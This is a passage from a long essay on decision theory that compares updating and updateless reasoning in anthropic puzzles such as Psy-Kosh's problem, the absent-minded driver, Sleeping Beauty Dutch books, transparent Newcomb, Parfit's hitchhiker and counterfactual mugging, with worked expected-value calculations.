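As in the calculator bet, the updated figure of $910 leaves out cases that the policy also governs. Half the time you aren't a decider, and the probability of tails is then 10%. If the others follow "yea" in those cases, the expected donation is 0.1 × $1,000 + 0.9 × $100 = $190. Averaging $910 and $190 gives the original $550.

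"Yea" gains $300 on tails and loses $600 on heads, so it is worth saying only if tails counts for more than twice as much as heads. The plan weights them equally. The decider who updates gives tails nine times the weight of heads, as though nine deciders produced nine donations, when together they produce only one. The correct calculation therefore doesn't use the factor of 9, but the updating decider uses it once. Updating also added one extra factor in the calculator bet. The total at stake there did grow with the number of bettors, so the correct calculation used the factor of 99 once, while the updating agent used it twice.

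Yudkowsky found the same thing in his own version. He first suspected that the problem came from adding up money over a varying number of green-room copies while also using the probability of being one of them. He then replaced the money with an outcome that doesn't depend on how many copies vote. A unanimous "yes" creates one paperclip if most rooms are green and destroys three if most are red. An agent that wants only paperclips values a unanimous "yes" at −1 beforehand and +0.6 after waking in a green room, so its preference still reverses.

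Another commenter suggested a variant in which the update does belong in the calculation. One outsider decides for the whole group after opening a random door and seeing whether the person behind it is a decider. The outsider should update, saying "yea" on finding a decider and "nay" otherwise. This raises an average of 0.5 × $910 + 0.5 × $700 = $805, which is better than always saying "nay". On heads, the outsider will usually open a non-decider's door and correctly say "nay". This can't happen in the original problem, because only deciders get to answer.

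Several commenters object to the $910 figure because a decider doesn't control the others' answers. If the others keep to the plan, a lone "yea" is worth 0.9 × $0 + 0.1 × $100 = $10, against $700 for "nay". If the others say "yea", then "yea" is worth $910 and "nay" only $70. Both unanimous policies are therefore person-by-person optimal, and a CDT agent who updates and expects the others to keep to the plan will keep to it too. Only a decider who updates and also treats the others' answers as matching whatever she chooses has a reason to depart from the plan.

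The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that dividing responsibility might cancel the update. A decider would claim one ninth of the credit for the donation on tails, and all of it on heads. As a commenter on *Solve Psy-kosh's non-anthropic problem* calculates, "yea" is then worth 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110, and "nay" is worth 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140. This restores the original plan of answering "nay", because dividing by nine cancels the factor of nine that the update added. But the division is harder to justify as a way of weighing a linked choice. If all nine deciders will give the same answer, each one's answer settles whether the charity gets $1,000 or $700, and the link gives her no reason to count only a ninth of the difference.

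### Keeping to a plan that nobody made

*SUDT* argues that Psy-Kosh's problem is a type of counterfactual mugging. If the coin landed tails, a decider who says "nay" gives up $300 for the charity so that it would have received $600 more had the coin landed heads. People who would accept that trade only if they had committed to it in advance will want to know whether the ten people actually met.

DiGiovanni relies on this distinction to defend the updating agent. An agent that can commit to a policy before the observation has nothing to update on yet, and it will choose the policy that is best ex ante. If it never had that opportunity, he sees no reason for it to decide as though it had not yet made the observation. Once a coin has landed, he says, the world where it landed the other way "simply doesn't exist". He thinks the agent should consider both how likely each world now is and how many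 linked agents that world contains.

That consideration has less force here than in a counterfactual mugging, where the agent knows how the coin landed. A decider still considers both heads and tails possible. She has ruled out only the cases in which she isn't a decider, and in each of those someone else faces the same question with the same donation at stake. If she cares only about the donation, it shouldn't matter to her who decides. The same holds for the calculator bet, where some copies see "true" whether X is true or not.

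DiGiovanni's other objection is that if the remedy were to stop updating, a person's confidence in X would have to depend on how altruistic she was and which decision theory she accepted. This is because updating causes the error only for agents who care about each other and count linked choices. He can think of no other subject where beliefs should work like that. His objection counts against changing one's beliefs to fit one's bets, but an updateless agent doesn't have to change them. As DiGiovanni notes, if the agent chooses the policy that is best ex ante, it doesn't matter which rule it used to form its beliefs. A decider can be 90% sure the coin landed tails, bet on it at those odds for a prize of her own, and still say "nay".

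## Which rule of updating fits which account of linked choices

The error in the calculator bet came from both updating and counting every linked bet, so an agent could avoid it by giving up either one. An older puzzle about a forgetful driver allows a cleaner comparison of the combinations, because it involves one person with one set of preferences.

### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein introduced the absent-minded driver in 1997. He is driving home on a highway with two exits. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and missing both is worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches the second he can't remember passing the first, so his policy is a single probability p of continuing at any exit he reaches.

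Before he sets off, he expects to get 4 with probability p(1 − p) and 1 with probability p². The policy is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is greatest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Always continuing earns 1 and always leaving earns 0, so he does best by randomizing.

When he arrives at an exit, he learns nothing new, because he was sure to reach at least one. His preferences haven't changed either, yet he may still want to abandon the plan. According to Battigalli (1997), one of Piccione and Rubinstein's main points is that the best plan made in advance need not be consistent over time.

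Whether the driver keeps to 2/3 depends on how he does the calculation. If he follows the plan on many nights, he reaches the first exit every time and the second on two nights out of three. Of all the occasions on which he finds himself at an exit, 3/5 are at the first and 2/5 at the second. Suppose he uses these weights as his probabilities, and counts only the choice he is making now. He assumes that if there is another exit ahead, he will continue past it with probability 2/3. The two options are then worth:

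- Leaving now: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6
- Continuing now: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

The two options have equal expected payoffs, so the driver has no reason to change the plan. The figure of 1.6 is higher than 4/3 because it is an average over exits instead of trips. Only trips that reach the second exit have a nonzero payoff, and each of those counts twice, once for each exit. This inflates both options in the same way, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them.

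A second driver uses the same weights but reasons that whatever he decides here, he decides at both exits. If he considers continuing with probability q at each, he values this at

3/5 × (4q − 3q²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3q),

which is greatest at q = 1/3. But a driver who continues less often also reaches the second exit less often, so his weights change to 3/4 and 1/4. With those weights the best q is 1/2, and he must revise again. His weights and his policy finally agree at q = 4/9, which is worth only about 1.19 per trip. If he instead lets the weights vary with q while he compares policies, he settles on about 0.53, which is still too low.

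His error is counting the second exit twice. The first term of the formula, 4q − 3q², is the value of the whole trip from the first exit, so it already includes what he will do at the second, and the other term counts the second exit again.

He can correct this by dropping the weights. If he gives each possible trip the probability it had before he set off, and assumes he makes the same choice at both exits, the policy is again worth 4q − 3q² and he chooses q = 2/3.

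The remaining combination drops the weights but counts only the present choice. This driver also keeps each trip's prior probability, and divides it equally between the exits on that trip. When he plans to continue with probability 2/3, he thinks he is at the first exit with probability 2/3. Continuing then looks better than leaving, by 5/3 to 4/3, so he raises p until the two are equal at about 0.74. The four drivers end up as follows:

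| | Counts only the present choice | Counts the choice at both exits |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights each trip by its number of exits** | 2/3, worth 1.33 | 4/9, worth 1.19 |
| **Does not weight trips** | 0.74, worth 1.32 | 2/3, worth 1.33 |

Two of the combinations agree with the original plan. One counts the number of exits only in the probabilities, and the other counts it only in the effects of the choice. Counting it in both places or in neither leads the driver away from the plan.

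In 1997, Aumann, Hart and Perry defended the combination in the top left cell. They argued that a driver at an exit controls only what he does there, so he should take his behavior at the other exit as given. They showed that a driver who reasons this way never has a reason to deviate from a plan that was best in advance.

The test requires a driver who can randomize. Suppose he can only continue for certain or leave for certain. If he expects always to continue, he is equally likely to be at either exit, and leaving is worth 2 while continuing is worth 1. If he expects always to leave, he must be at the first exit, and continuing once would earn him 4. Whichever choice he expects to make, he prefers the other. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer allow their agents to randomize partly because their version of CDT works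 badly otherwise. The driver who uses no weights and counts both choices avoids this problem, because he compares 1 for continuing with 0 for leaving and continues.

### Sleeping Beauty's bets

The driver's 3/5 is a *self-locating belief*, a belief about which of several indistinguishable observers one is or which of several indistinguishable moments it is. Philosophers have mostly argued about such beliefs through the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and experimenters toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and, if the coin landed tails, again on Tuesday, after a drug has erased her memory of Monday. When she wakes, how probable should she think heads is?

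"Halfers" answer 1/2, because she knew she would wake at least once and has learned nothing about the coin. "Thirders" answer 1/3, because if the experimenters repeated this many times, a third of her awakenings would follow heads. Thirders weight each possible world by its number of awakenings, as the first driver weighted trips by their number of exits.

One way to test the two answers is a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that somebody would accept one at a time but that together guarantee a loss. Conitzer describes one that Christopher Hitchcock devised against halfers. On Sunday, a bookmaker sells Beauty a bet that costs 15 and returns 30 on tails. Each time she wakes, he sells her a bet that costs 10 and returns 20 on heads. On heads, she loses 15 and gains 10, a net loss of 5. On tails, she gains 15 but loses 10 twice, which is also a net loss of 5.

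The philosopher Rachael Briggs built a similar Dutch book against thirders who follow EDT. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* presents it with small adjustable margins. In one version, Beauty can accept a bet on Sunday that gains 17 on heads and loses 14 on tails. At each awakening, she can accept another that loses 19 on heads and gains 6 on tails. If she takes every bet, she loses 2 on heads and also loses 2 on tails, where she wins the second bet twice.

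Everybody accepts both Sunday bets, at least with a small sweetener for Hitchcock's. What matters is what Beauty thinks of the bets when she wakes:

| | Hitchcock's waking bet | Briggs's waking bet |
|---|---|---|
| **Halfer, counts this bet only** | 0 | −6.50 |
| **Halfer, counts every awakening** | −5 | −3.50 |
| **Thirder, counts this bet only** | −3.33 | −2.33 |
| **Thirder, counts every awakening** | −10 | +1.67 |

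A halfer who follows CDT is indifferent to Hitchcock's bet, so she could be exploited at a slightly better price. A thirder who follows EDT accepts Briggs's bet. A thirder who follows CDT and a halfer who follows EDT refuse both bets.

Briggs proved that this is no coincidence. Let P(W) be the prior probability of a possible world W, N(W) the number of awakenings in it, and X(W) what the bet pays there each time. A person deciding in advance whether always to take the bet should accept if the sum of

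P(W) × N(W) × X(W)

over all worlds is positive. A causal thirder gets the factor N(W) from her probabilities, and an evidential halfer gets it from supposing that she makes the same choice at every awakening. An evidential thirder multiplies by N(W) twice, and a causal halfer leaves it out.

Beauty's bets therefore can't settle what she should believe unless we already know how she should count her choices. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) uses this to defend halfers, arguing that CDT is the wrong decision theory for the problem and so Hitchcock's Dutch book doesn't threaten them. The defense is consistent, but a thirder can use the same reasoning to reject EDT. Both sides need some other reason for their choice of decision theory.

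The pairing also requires a "double halfer", who still gives heads a probability of 1/2 after learning that it is Monday. Other halfers raise it to 2/3, because learning that it isn't Tuesday counts against tails. Kai Draper and Joel Pust proposed a Dutch book in which somebody tells Beauty that it is Monday before offering her a bet. Conitzer notes that it works against these other halfers, whatever their decision theory, but not against double halfers.

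### A lottery with copies

In the driver's problem, counting the exits twice reduced the trip's value by about a tenth. The loss can be much greater if the agent controls how many instances of itself will exist. In a reply to Christiano's calculator argument, a commenter imagines an agent that cares only about how much money goes to a certain charity. It can donate $10, or spend the $10 on a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100 for the charity. It can also cheaply create up to 1,000 copies of itself, in any state of mind it likes.

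The ticket is a bad buy, since it brings in $1 on average. But suppose the agent plans to buy the ticket and, if it wins, to make 1,000 copies with exactly the observations it has now. If it forms its beliefs as a thirder, it weights winning by 1,001 instances and losing by one. The probability that it is in a world where it wins becomes

(0.01 × 1,001) / (0.01 × 1,001 + 0.99 × 1) = 10.01/11 = 0.91.

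The plan therefore appears to be worth $91 to the charity, compared with $10 for a plain donation. An agent that follows EDT and updates in this way will buy the ticket, although the copies do nothing for the charity.

An agent that uses either consistent pairing of updating rule and decision theory refuses to buy a ticket. A halfer who follows EDT leaves the chance of winning at 1%, because an agent with these observations exists whether it wins or loses. It therefore values the plan at $1. A thirder who follows CDT considers what its own purchase would change. If it is the original, buying a ticket turns $10 into an average of $1. If it is one of the copies, the draw has already happened and its choice makes no difference, so it donates the $10 rather than buying a ticket.

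The inflated average didn't harm the first driver, but it does harm here. He compared two actions using the same fixed weights, so the inflation was the same for both. The evidential thirder compares two plans that produce different numbers of observers, and the inflation favors only one of them.

DiGiovanni's point that an updating agent can commit to a policy in advance is a reasonable answer to Briggs's Dutch book, because on Sunday Beauty can see that taking both bets would lose money. It helps less with the lottery, because the copies would have the same observations as the agent deciding whether to commit, so the commitment itself looks attractive. DiGiovanni accepts that "managing the anthropic news", as he calls it, is quite counterintuitive, but he doesn't think the problem differs in kind from familiar objections to EDT, such as the smoking lesion, which some defenders of EDT are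 willing to accept. However, an agent in the smoking lesion only avoids bad news about a fact it can't change, while the lottery agent's estimate rises because it plans to create observers who will share its present evidence.

### What the theorems guarantee

The results behind the two pairings are more limited than the driver and Beauty might suggest. In problems where every linked party is an exact copy, Piccione and Rubinstein proved that a causal thirder can accept any policy that is best ex ante. "Accept" means that if she expects to follow the policy everywhere else, no other action looks better to her now. In 2022, Oesterheld and Conitzer showed exactly which policies she can accept. They are those where a small shift in probability towards any one action wouldn't raise the ex ante expected utility:

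d/dε EU(π + ε(a − π)) ≤ 0 at ε = 0, for every action a.

Here π is the policy, a is the policy of always taking that action, and ε is the size of the shift. For the driver, the slope of 4p − 3p² is 4 − 6p, so only p = 2/3 meets the condition. In general, the condition only rules out improvements by small changes. It can hold at a local peak well below the highest one, or even at the bottom of a valley, where the slope is also zero.

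*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) compares both pairings with the ex ante optimum in problems where the agent may face several different situations. An evidential halfer considers changing her policy on every occasion when she would have her present information, and keeps it fixed for every other situation. This always finds the best policy if there is only one such situation, as in the driver's problem, but may not if there are more. In the version of the numbered-copies game where two Bs pay more than two As, "A for both" satisfies both pairings, because switching alone loses money.

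An ex ante optimal policy always satisfies both pairings. The two pairings accept the same policies in any problem where the agent never faces the same situation twice in one run, but they differ in how hard it is to find a policy that satisfies them. Tewolde and colleagues show that finding an ex ante optimal policy is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an algorithm that does it quickly in every case, and that finding a policy that satisfies the evidential pairing is also NP-hard. Gradient methods look for the kind of policy that satisfies the causal pairing, which they can approach through repeated small improvements.

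The causal pairing has a stronger guarantee in one class of problems. Conitzer, in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, considers games in which the total payout is the sum of what Beauty earns at each awakening. In these games a causal thirder maximizes the payout expected in advance, while a causal halfer sometimes doesn't. No choice changes what another is worth, so a causal thirder can't get stuck with a set of choices that no single change would improve but that still isn't the best.

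In *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) extended the causal approach to games with several forgetful players and proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium of this kind. An equilibrium is a set of policies that no player has reason to depart from alone, so it needn't be good for any of them.

### Predictors who are not copies

So far, the linked choices have all been made by exact copies. Cooper and colleagues ask whether a causal thirder can also do well against a predictor. They suggest that she should allow for the possibility that she is a simulation run to make the prediction.

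In a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor is right 75% of the time, one can model her as tossing a fair coin. On heads, she decides at random whether to fill the opaque box. On tails, she simulates you and fills the box if the simulation takes only that box. You decide once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, as in Sleeping Beauty. A thirder therefore assigns probability 1/3 to being the simulation, and a halfer assigns 1/4.

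With $1,000 in the transparent box, the thirder and the halfer will both take only the opaque box, even if they follow CDT. With $400,000 in the transparent box, they choose differently. Taking one box is then worth $750,000 ex ante, and taking two is worth $650,000. The thirder assigns probability 1/3 to being the simulation, in which case taking one box gains $1,000,000, and 2/3 to not being the simulation, in which case it loses $400,000. She therefore expects a net gain of about $67,000 from taking one box. The halfer assigns probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4 instead and expects a net loss of $50,000, so she takes both boxes and on average ends up $100,000 worse off.

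Few linked parties behave so simply. In one of their examples, Dorothea faces a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who has to decide twice without remembering the first time. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she does so on both occasions. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only she defects, 0 if only Theodora defects, and 2 if both defect. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate on each occasion with probability

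F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

This formula is equivalent to Theodora running three independent simulations of Dorothea, then following the majority with probability 5/6 and going against it with probability 1/6. Theodora does this twice, so there are six simulations and one real Dorothea, and as a thirder Dorothea believes that she is a simulation with probability 6/7. She can then accept three different policies:

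| Probability of cooperating | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| **0** | 2.08 |
| **About 0.36** | 1.68 |
| **About 0.88** | 2.19 |

The third is the best policy available, and the second is the worst. If she expects to follow the second, she sees nothing to gain from either action. Her beliefs are compatible with the best policy but don't lead her to it.

Simulations that only sample the agent's actions can reproduce a link exactly only if F is a polynomial that can be written with no negative coefficients. For other links, Cooper and colleagues require only that the model correctly represent the effects of small changes in the agent's policy, which is possible whenever F is differentiable. They also define a more general rule, "Generalised Generalised Thirding", that needs no simulations. It weights each linked party by roughly how strongly that party's policy responds to a change in the agent's.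 With these weights, the policies a CDT agent can accept are again exactly those that no small shift improves, including the best policy.

Their results require the link to be at least continuous, which rules out a predictor who fills the box only for people who are certain to take one box. They also require linked parties to randomize independently each time they act. Cooper and colleagues show that both assumptions are needed. Their main setting also has a single policy that can't vary with what the agent sees, so it leaves out private observations, though an appendix gives some results for that case.

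It is also doubtful whether the weights are beliefs in the ordinary sense. In another version of the twins' problem, one construction gives Dorothea a probability of 1/3 of being herself and another gives 1/6, but both lead her to cooperate. A person who wants to know how likely she is to be a simulation would expect two equally good models to give the same answer. If the probabilities only have to produce the right decision, any weights that do so will work.

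### Beauty in rooms of different colors

The evidential pairing depends on Beauty having the same information every time she wakes. Conitzer removes this condition in his Dutch book. Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday without remembering any earlier awakening, and only the color of her room varies. One coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black, and a second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite color to Monday's.

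The bookmaker offers two bets:

- **Before the experiment:** a bet that costs 20 and returns 42 if the second coin lands on grey.
- **In every white or black room:** a bet that costs 24 and returns 33 if the second coin lands on "opposite".

The four possible results are equally likely:

| | White, then grey | White, then black | Black, then white | Black, then grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First bet** | +22 | −20 | −20 | +22 |
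| **Monday's bet** | −24 | +9 | +9 | −24 |
| **Tuesday's bet** | none | +9 | +9 | none |
| **Total** | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Beauty has good reason to take the first bet, which gains 1 on average. Suppose she then wakes in a white room. This rules out "black, then grey", and the other three results remain equally likely. Halfers and thirders agree on that, because each of the three contains two awakenings, exactly one of which is in a white room. She is now 2/3 confident that the second coin landed on "opposite".

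If she follows CDT, she counts only the bet in front of her. It costs 24 and returns 2/3 × 33 = 22 on average, so she refuses. If she follows EDT, she reasons that accepting in a white room means she would also accept in a black one. In the two cases where there is a black room, she therefore wins both bets and gains 18. Accepting appears to be worth

2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = +4,

and she accepts. In a black room she reasons the same way, and so she is sure to lose 2.

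Always accepting the second bet loses 3 on average. Seeing the white room rules out the one case where accepting in a black room loses money, but she still counts the cases where it makes money. Neither view of self-locating belief helps her, because each remaining case has only one white room, so there is nothing to weight. Conitzer explains that an evidential halfer normally counts her choice several times and fails to weight worlds by their number of awakenings, and that these two mistakes cancel out. When her linked choices follow different observations, she makes only the first mistake.

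The argument assumes symmetry, meaning that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. The link needn't be perfect. If accepting in one room raises the probability of accepting in the other by d, the bet appears to be worth 6 + 6d − 8, which is positive when d is more than 1/3.

Beauty can avoid the Dutch book by insisting that her choice in a white room is no evidence of what she chooses in a black one. Conitzer grants that this might be right if a brain scan had shown that she uses separate parts of her brain in the two rooms. But the scan might equally have shown that color has no influence on her decisions, and the Dutch book needs to work in only one such case to show a problem with EDT. Even without a scan, he thinks it is natural to assume that her choices are linked. If you see Kim being kind to somebody on her left, you will expect her to be kind to people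 on her right, unless you know of some relevant difference between the two sides.

A Dutch book is also unfair if the bookmaker knows more than his customer. Hitchcock gave an example against thirders with a Sunday bet that costs 15 and returns 30 on heads, and a second bet, offered only on Monday, that costs 20 and returns 30 on tails. A thirder might take both and lose 5, but only because the bookmaker knows that it is Monday. If Beauty knew that he never offered the second bet on Tuesday, she could infer from the offer that it was Monday, and she would refuse. In Conitzer's Dutch book, the bookmaker needs to know only the color of the room, which Beauty can see. He could take the same drug as Beauty and still offer the right bets, and she could know his whole strategy in advance.

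Memory loss isn't essential either. Suppose we replace Beauty with two psychological twins, one who wakes whenever there is a white room and one who wakes whenever there is a black one. They share a bank account and both want to maximize it. If they follow EDT, they take the same bets as Beauty and lose the same amount. Conitzer is more cautious about calling the twins irrational, because groups of rational people can do badly together. But the usual examples, such as the prisoner's dilemma, involve people who want different things, while the twins want the same thing.

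DiGiovanni sees the case as evidence that giving up anthropic updating doesn't make EDT safe. He notes that the proof that an evidential halfer does as well as possible ex ante requires that other agents act as she does exactly when they are in her situation, and that she cares about their payoffs as much as her own. The white and black rooms violate the first condition. Evaluating the policy by the prior doesn't depend on either pairing. Before the coins land, accepting in white rooms has an expected loss of 1.5, and so does accepting in black rooms. An updateless Beauty therefore refuses in both, whatever she believes about the link between them.

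### Leaving out self-locating probabilities

If only the combination of beliefs and counting matters, one might do without the beliefs, as Armstrong (2017) proposes in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*. His theory selects the best linked decision using only what halfers and thirders already agree on: the ordinary probability of the coin, what Beauty values, and the fact that identical copies choose alike. He describes it as a version of updateless and functional decision theory for such problems.

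For example, suppose that instead of waking one person once or twice, the experimenters create one copy of Beauty on heads and two on tails. Each copy can buy a coupon that costs x and pays 1 on tails. If the copies want to maximize their total wealth, buying is worth

1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × 2(1 − x),

so they should pay up to 2/3. If they want to maximize the average wealth per copy, the factor of 2 disappears and they should pay only up to 1/2. The first group bets as if tails had a probability of 2/3 and the second as if it had a probability of 1/2, but neither has had to decide which probability is correct. They differ only in what they want.

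Armstrong thinks the usual arguments for having a definite probability fail in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Defining probability as long-run frequency doesn't give a single answer, because how often Beauty's guess about the coin is right depends on whether one counts awakenings or experiments. Dutch book arguments don't favor halfers or thirders unless one also specifies how much each copy of Beauty cares about the others.

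He derives the theory's advice from a few principles. One is that an agent can commit itself to a future decision, unless its later self won't remember the commitment or will want something else. Another is that how a problem arose doesn't matter if the agents, choices, consequences and probabilities are the same. He imagines offering to sell Beauty back her memory of life before the experiment. She has no reason to buy it, since it wouldn't help her choose. If the memory doesn't matter, copies that never had a Sunday in which to plan should still choose as if they had.

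These principles cover only identical copies. For agents that differ, the theory relies on "self-confirming linkings". These are beliefs about how one's decision relates to another agent's, and they become true if everyone holds them. The twins in the white and black rooms could safely adopt such a belief. They would expect to choose alike, calculate from the ordinary probabilities that accepting everywhere loses 3, and refuse.

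The theory is less useful for selfish copies. They all describe their preferences as "everything to me", but they want different outcomes because each means a different person by "me". Armstrong finds that two definitions of selfishness lead to different decisions, so one has to settle what a copy counts as itself before applying the theory to it.

DiGiovanni objects to the broader idea that beliefs matter only for the decisions they produce. He asks whether a person who would make only one decision in her life, and couldn't be exploited by a series of bets, should have no view about how likely things are. He thinks she should work out what she really expects and then act on it. Armstrong's copies can also have an opinion about the coin, but they don't use it to price the coupon.

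## Observations that reveal what the linked computation did

In the cases so far, a private observation has at most changed a copy's estimate of how likely its twin is to cooperate. Other observations reveal what the linked computation did, or the result of a coin flip that decided the agent's situation. These are the hardest to set aside, because an agent that updates on them no longer has a reason to care about the link.

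In the copies' game, suppose a copy that follows EDT expects its twin's choice to match its own with probability 0.9. It values cooperating at 1.8 and defecting at 1.2, so it plans to cooperate. Then a screen in its room shows that the twin has cooperated. The copy now assigns probability 1 to the twin's cooperation, and conditioning on its own choice can't change that. Cooperating is now worth 2 and defecting 3. If the screen had shown the twin defecting, the values would have been 0 and 1. The copy therefore defects in both cases, as it would under CDT.

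### Simulating the other player

Wei Dai described a case in which a program running UDT1 loses its link to another program, even though UDT1 doesn't update on observations. Two similar but not identical programs play the prisoner's dilemma in turn. A slow program moves first, and a fast program sees that move before it chooses. The fast program has enough computing power to simulate the slow one and calculate its move within its "mathematical intuition", the component that assigns probabilities to what programs will do. Once the fast program is certain of the slow program's move, it no longer treats its own choice as linked to that move, so it defects. The slow program predicts this and defects too, so each gets 1 instead of the 2 each would get if both cooperated.

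Somebody asked Dai why the fast program would provoke mutual defection. He answered that it has no choice, because his theory optimizes the program's output but not the workings of its mathematical intuition. A general ban on simulating opponents wouldn't solve this, since simulation is useful in games like rock-paper-scissors. Another participant asked how the slow program could predict an opponent it is too slow to simulate. The slow program may not need a simulation, because it can work out that any opponent that already knows the slow program's move and treats that move as fixed will gain by defecting. Dai added the case to his list of unsolved problems.

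The fast program would do better with a policy that gives the slow one a reason to cooperate. Suppose the slow program correctly foresees the reply to each of its moves and picks the move that is best for itself:

| Fast program's policy | Slow program's best move | Fast program gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | Defect | 0 |
| **Always defect** | Defect | 1 |
| **Copy the slow program's move** | Cooperate | 2 |
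| **Do the opposite** | Defect | 0 |

Copying the slow program's move is the best policy as judged before the observation, and it uses the observation. However, it requires the fast program to cooperate after seeing the slow one cooperate, even though defecting would then earn it 3 instead of 2.

### Transparent boxes and a ride out of the desert

In Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, so the agent can see what the predictor did. Yudkowsky and Soares specify that the predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will leave the $1,000 in box A. A CDT or EDT agent that sees two full boxes and updates on this compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both.

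An updateless agent compares policies by the prior. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent whose policy is to leave the $1,000 sees two full boxes 99% of the time. When she errs and box B is empty, the agent can take the $1,000 without any penalty, because the prediction concerned only what it would do on seeing full boxes. The two policies are worth:

- Leave the $1,000: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
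- Take both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The updateless agent would therefore leave $1,000 that it can see and could pick up, even if the predictor were right only 51% of the time.

In *Parfit's hitchhiker*, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers a ride to the city if the agent will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. She can't enforce the deal once they arrive, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether the agent is lying about paying. Dying is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. In the city, an updating agent sees nothing to gain by paying and refuses. Before the driver makes up her mind, the policies are worth:

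- Pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
- Refuse: 0.01 × $0 + 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) = −$990,000

Paying is better by $979,010, the same as the difference between the two policies for the transparent boxes. The differences match because adding $1,001,000 to every outcome of the hitchhiker's problem turns it into the transparent-boxes problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares use this equivalence to question the intuition that one should pay the driver but take both boxes. They suspect the intuition comes from the framing, since refusing to pay also betrays somebody who saved your life. Carlsmith would happily pay the driver but shares their suspicion. He would rather test his intuition with an unconscious machine that requires you to burn the money and destroys itself before you reach the ATM.

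Intuitions about the boxes also vary. Yudkowsky and Soares describe taking both transparent boxes as the most common view. But in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reports that many of his undergraduates who took one box in the original problem agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning also applied when both boxes were transparent. They were thinking about the benefits of committing themselves to one box, so few of them were following EDT.

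### Paying after an unlucky toss

The agent who pays the driver got out of the desert because she is the kind of person who pays. In counterfactual mugging, you are asked to pay without having received any such benefit. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, she gives you $10,000 if she predicts that you would have handed over $100 on tails. On tails, she asks you for the $100. The coin has landed tails, and you must decide whether to pay.

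An updating agent refuses to pay because it compares losing $100 with losing nothing. An updateless agent pays because, under the prior, a policy of paying is worth 1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. If the predictor is right only 99% of the time, paying is worth $4,900 and refusing is worth $50, so the advantage of paying falls to $4,850. It disappears only if her accuracy drops to 50.5%. A harder variant replaces the coin with a mathematical fact.

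| | Updating agent | Updateless agent | Ex ante advantage of the updateless choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Transparent boxes** | Takes both | Leaves the $1,000 | $979,010 |
| **Hitchhiker in the city** | Refuses | Pays $1,000 | $979,010 |
| **Counterfactual mugging** | Refuses | Pays $100 | $4,950 |

The counterfactual mugging is a purer test of updatelessness than the hitchhiker case. Of a thousand hitchhikers who would pay the driver, about 990 reach the city. But everyone who hands over $100 in the mugging ends up $100 poorer, and the $10,000 goes to other people, whose coin landed heads. The argument for paying in the mugging therefore rests entirely on giving weight to an outcome that the agent knows didn't happen. Someone could accept paying in the hitchhiker case, because people who pay there generally do well, and still reject it in the mugging.

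### A letter that creates a link

Updating can also make an agent see a link where there was none before. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a blackmail problem by Soares and Fallenstein. A homeowner has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest but greedy predictor finds out whether the rumor is true and predicts whether the homeowner would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter only if there are no termites and the homeowner will pay, or there are termites and the homeowner will refuse. The letter explains all this.

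Suppose the letter arrives. Under EDT, paying implies that there are no termites and she loses $1,000, while refusing implies that there are termites and she loses $1,000,000. An EDT agent who updates on the letter therefore pays. Knowing her own mind perfectly wouldn't help her, because the reasoning doesn't depend on a hidden cause of her choice.

Judged by the prior probability of termites, paying has no such advantage. Suppose that probability is 1%. A homeowner who would pay gets the letter whenever her house is clean. Her expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 to the predictor plus 0.01 × $1,000,000 from termites, or $10,990. A homeowner who would refuse gets the letter only when she has termites, and her expected loss is $10,000. A policy of paying therefore costs $990 more on average, and it affects when the letter arrives but not whether the house has termites.

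CDT agents also refuse, since paying can't remove termites. But they do badly in Carlsmith's more aggressive version, where the predictor writes to everyone once a year, infests the houses of people she expects to refuse, and leaves the other houses alone. CDT agents still refuse and lose $1,000,000 a year, while an updateless agent pays the $1,000. Carlsmith considers the original letter a fairly damning counterexample to EDT, but finds paying more intuitive in his own version. Judging policies by the prior gives the answer he prefers in both cases.

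### Choosing a known loss

The main objection to ignoring these observations is that it leads people to knowingly choose a loss. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill says this violates a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*, which is that if you are certain what state the world is in and what each option will bring you, you should take the option that brings you the most. He thinks any plausible decision theory should satisfy this principle, since no uncertainty is left for an expected-utility calculation to handle.

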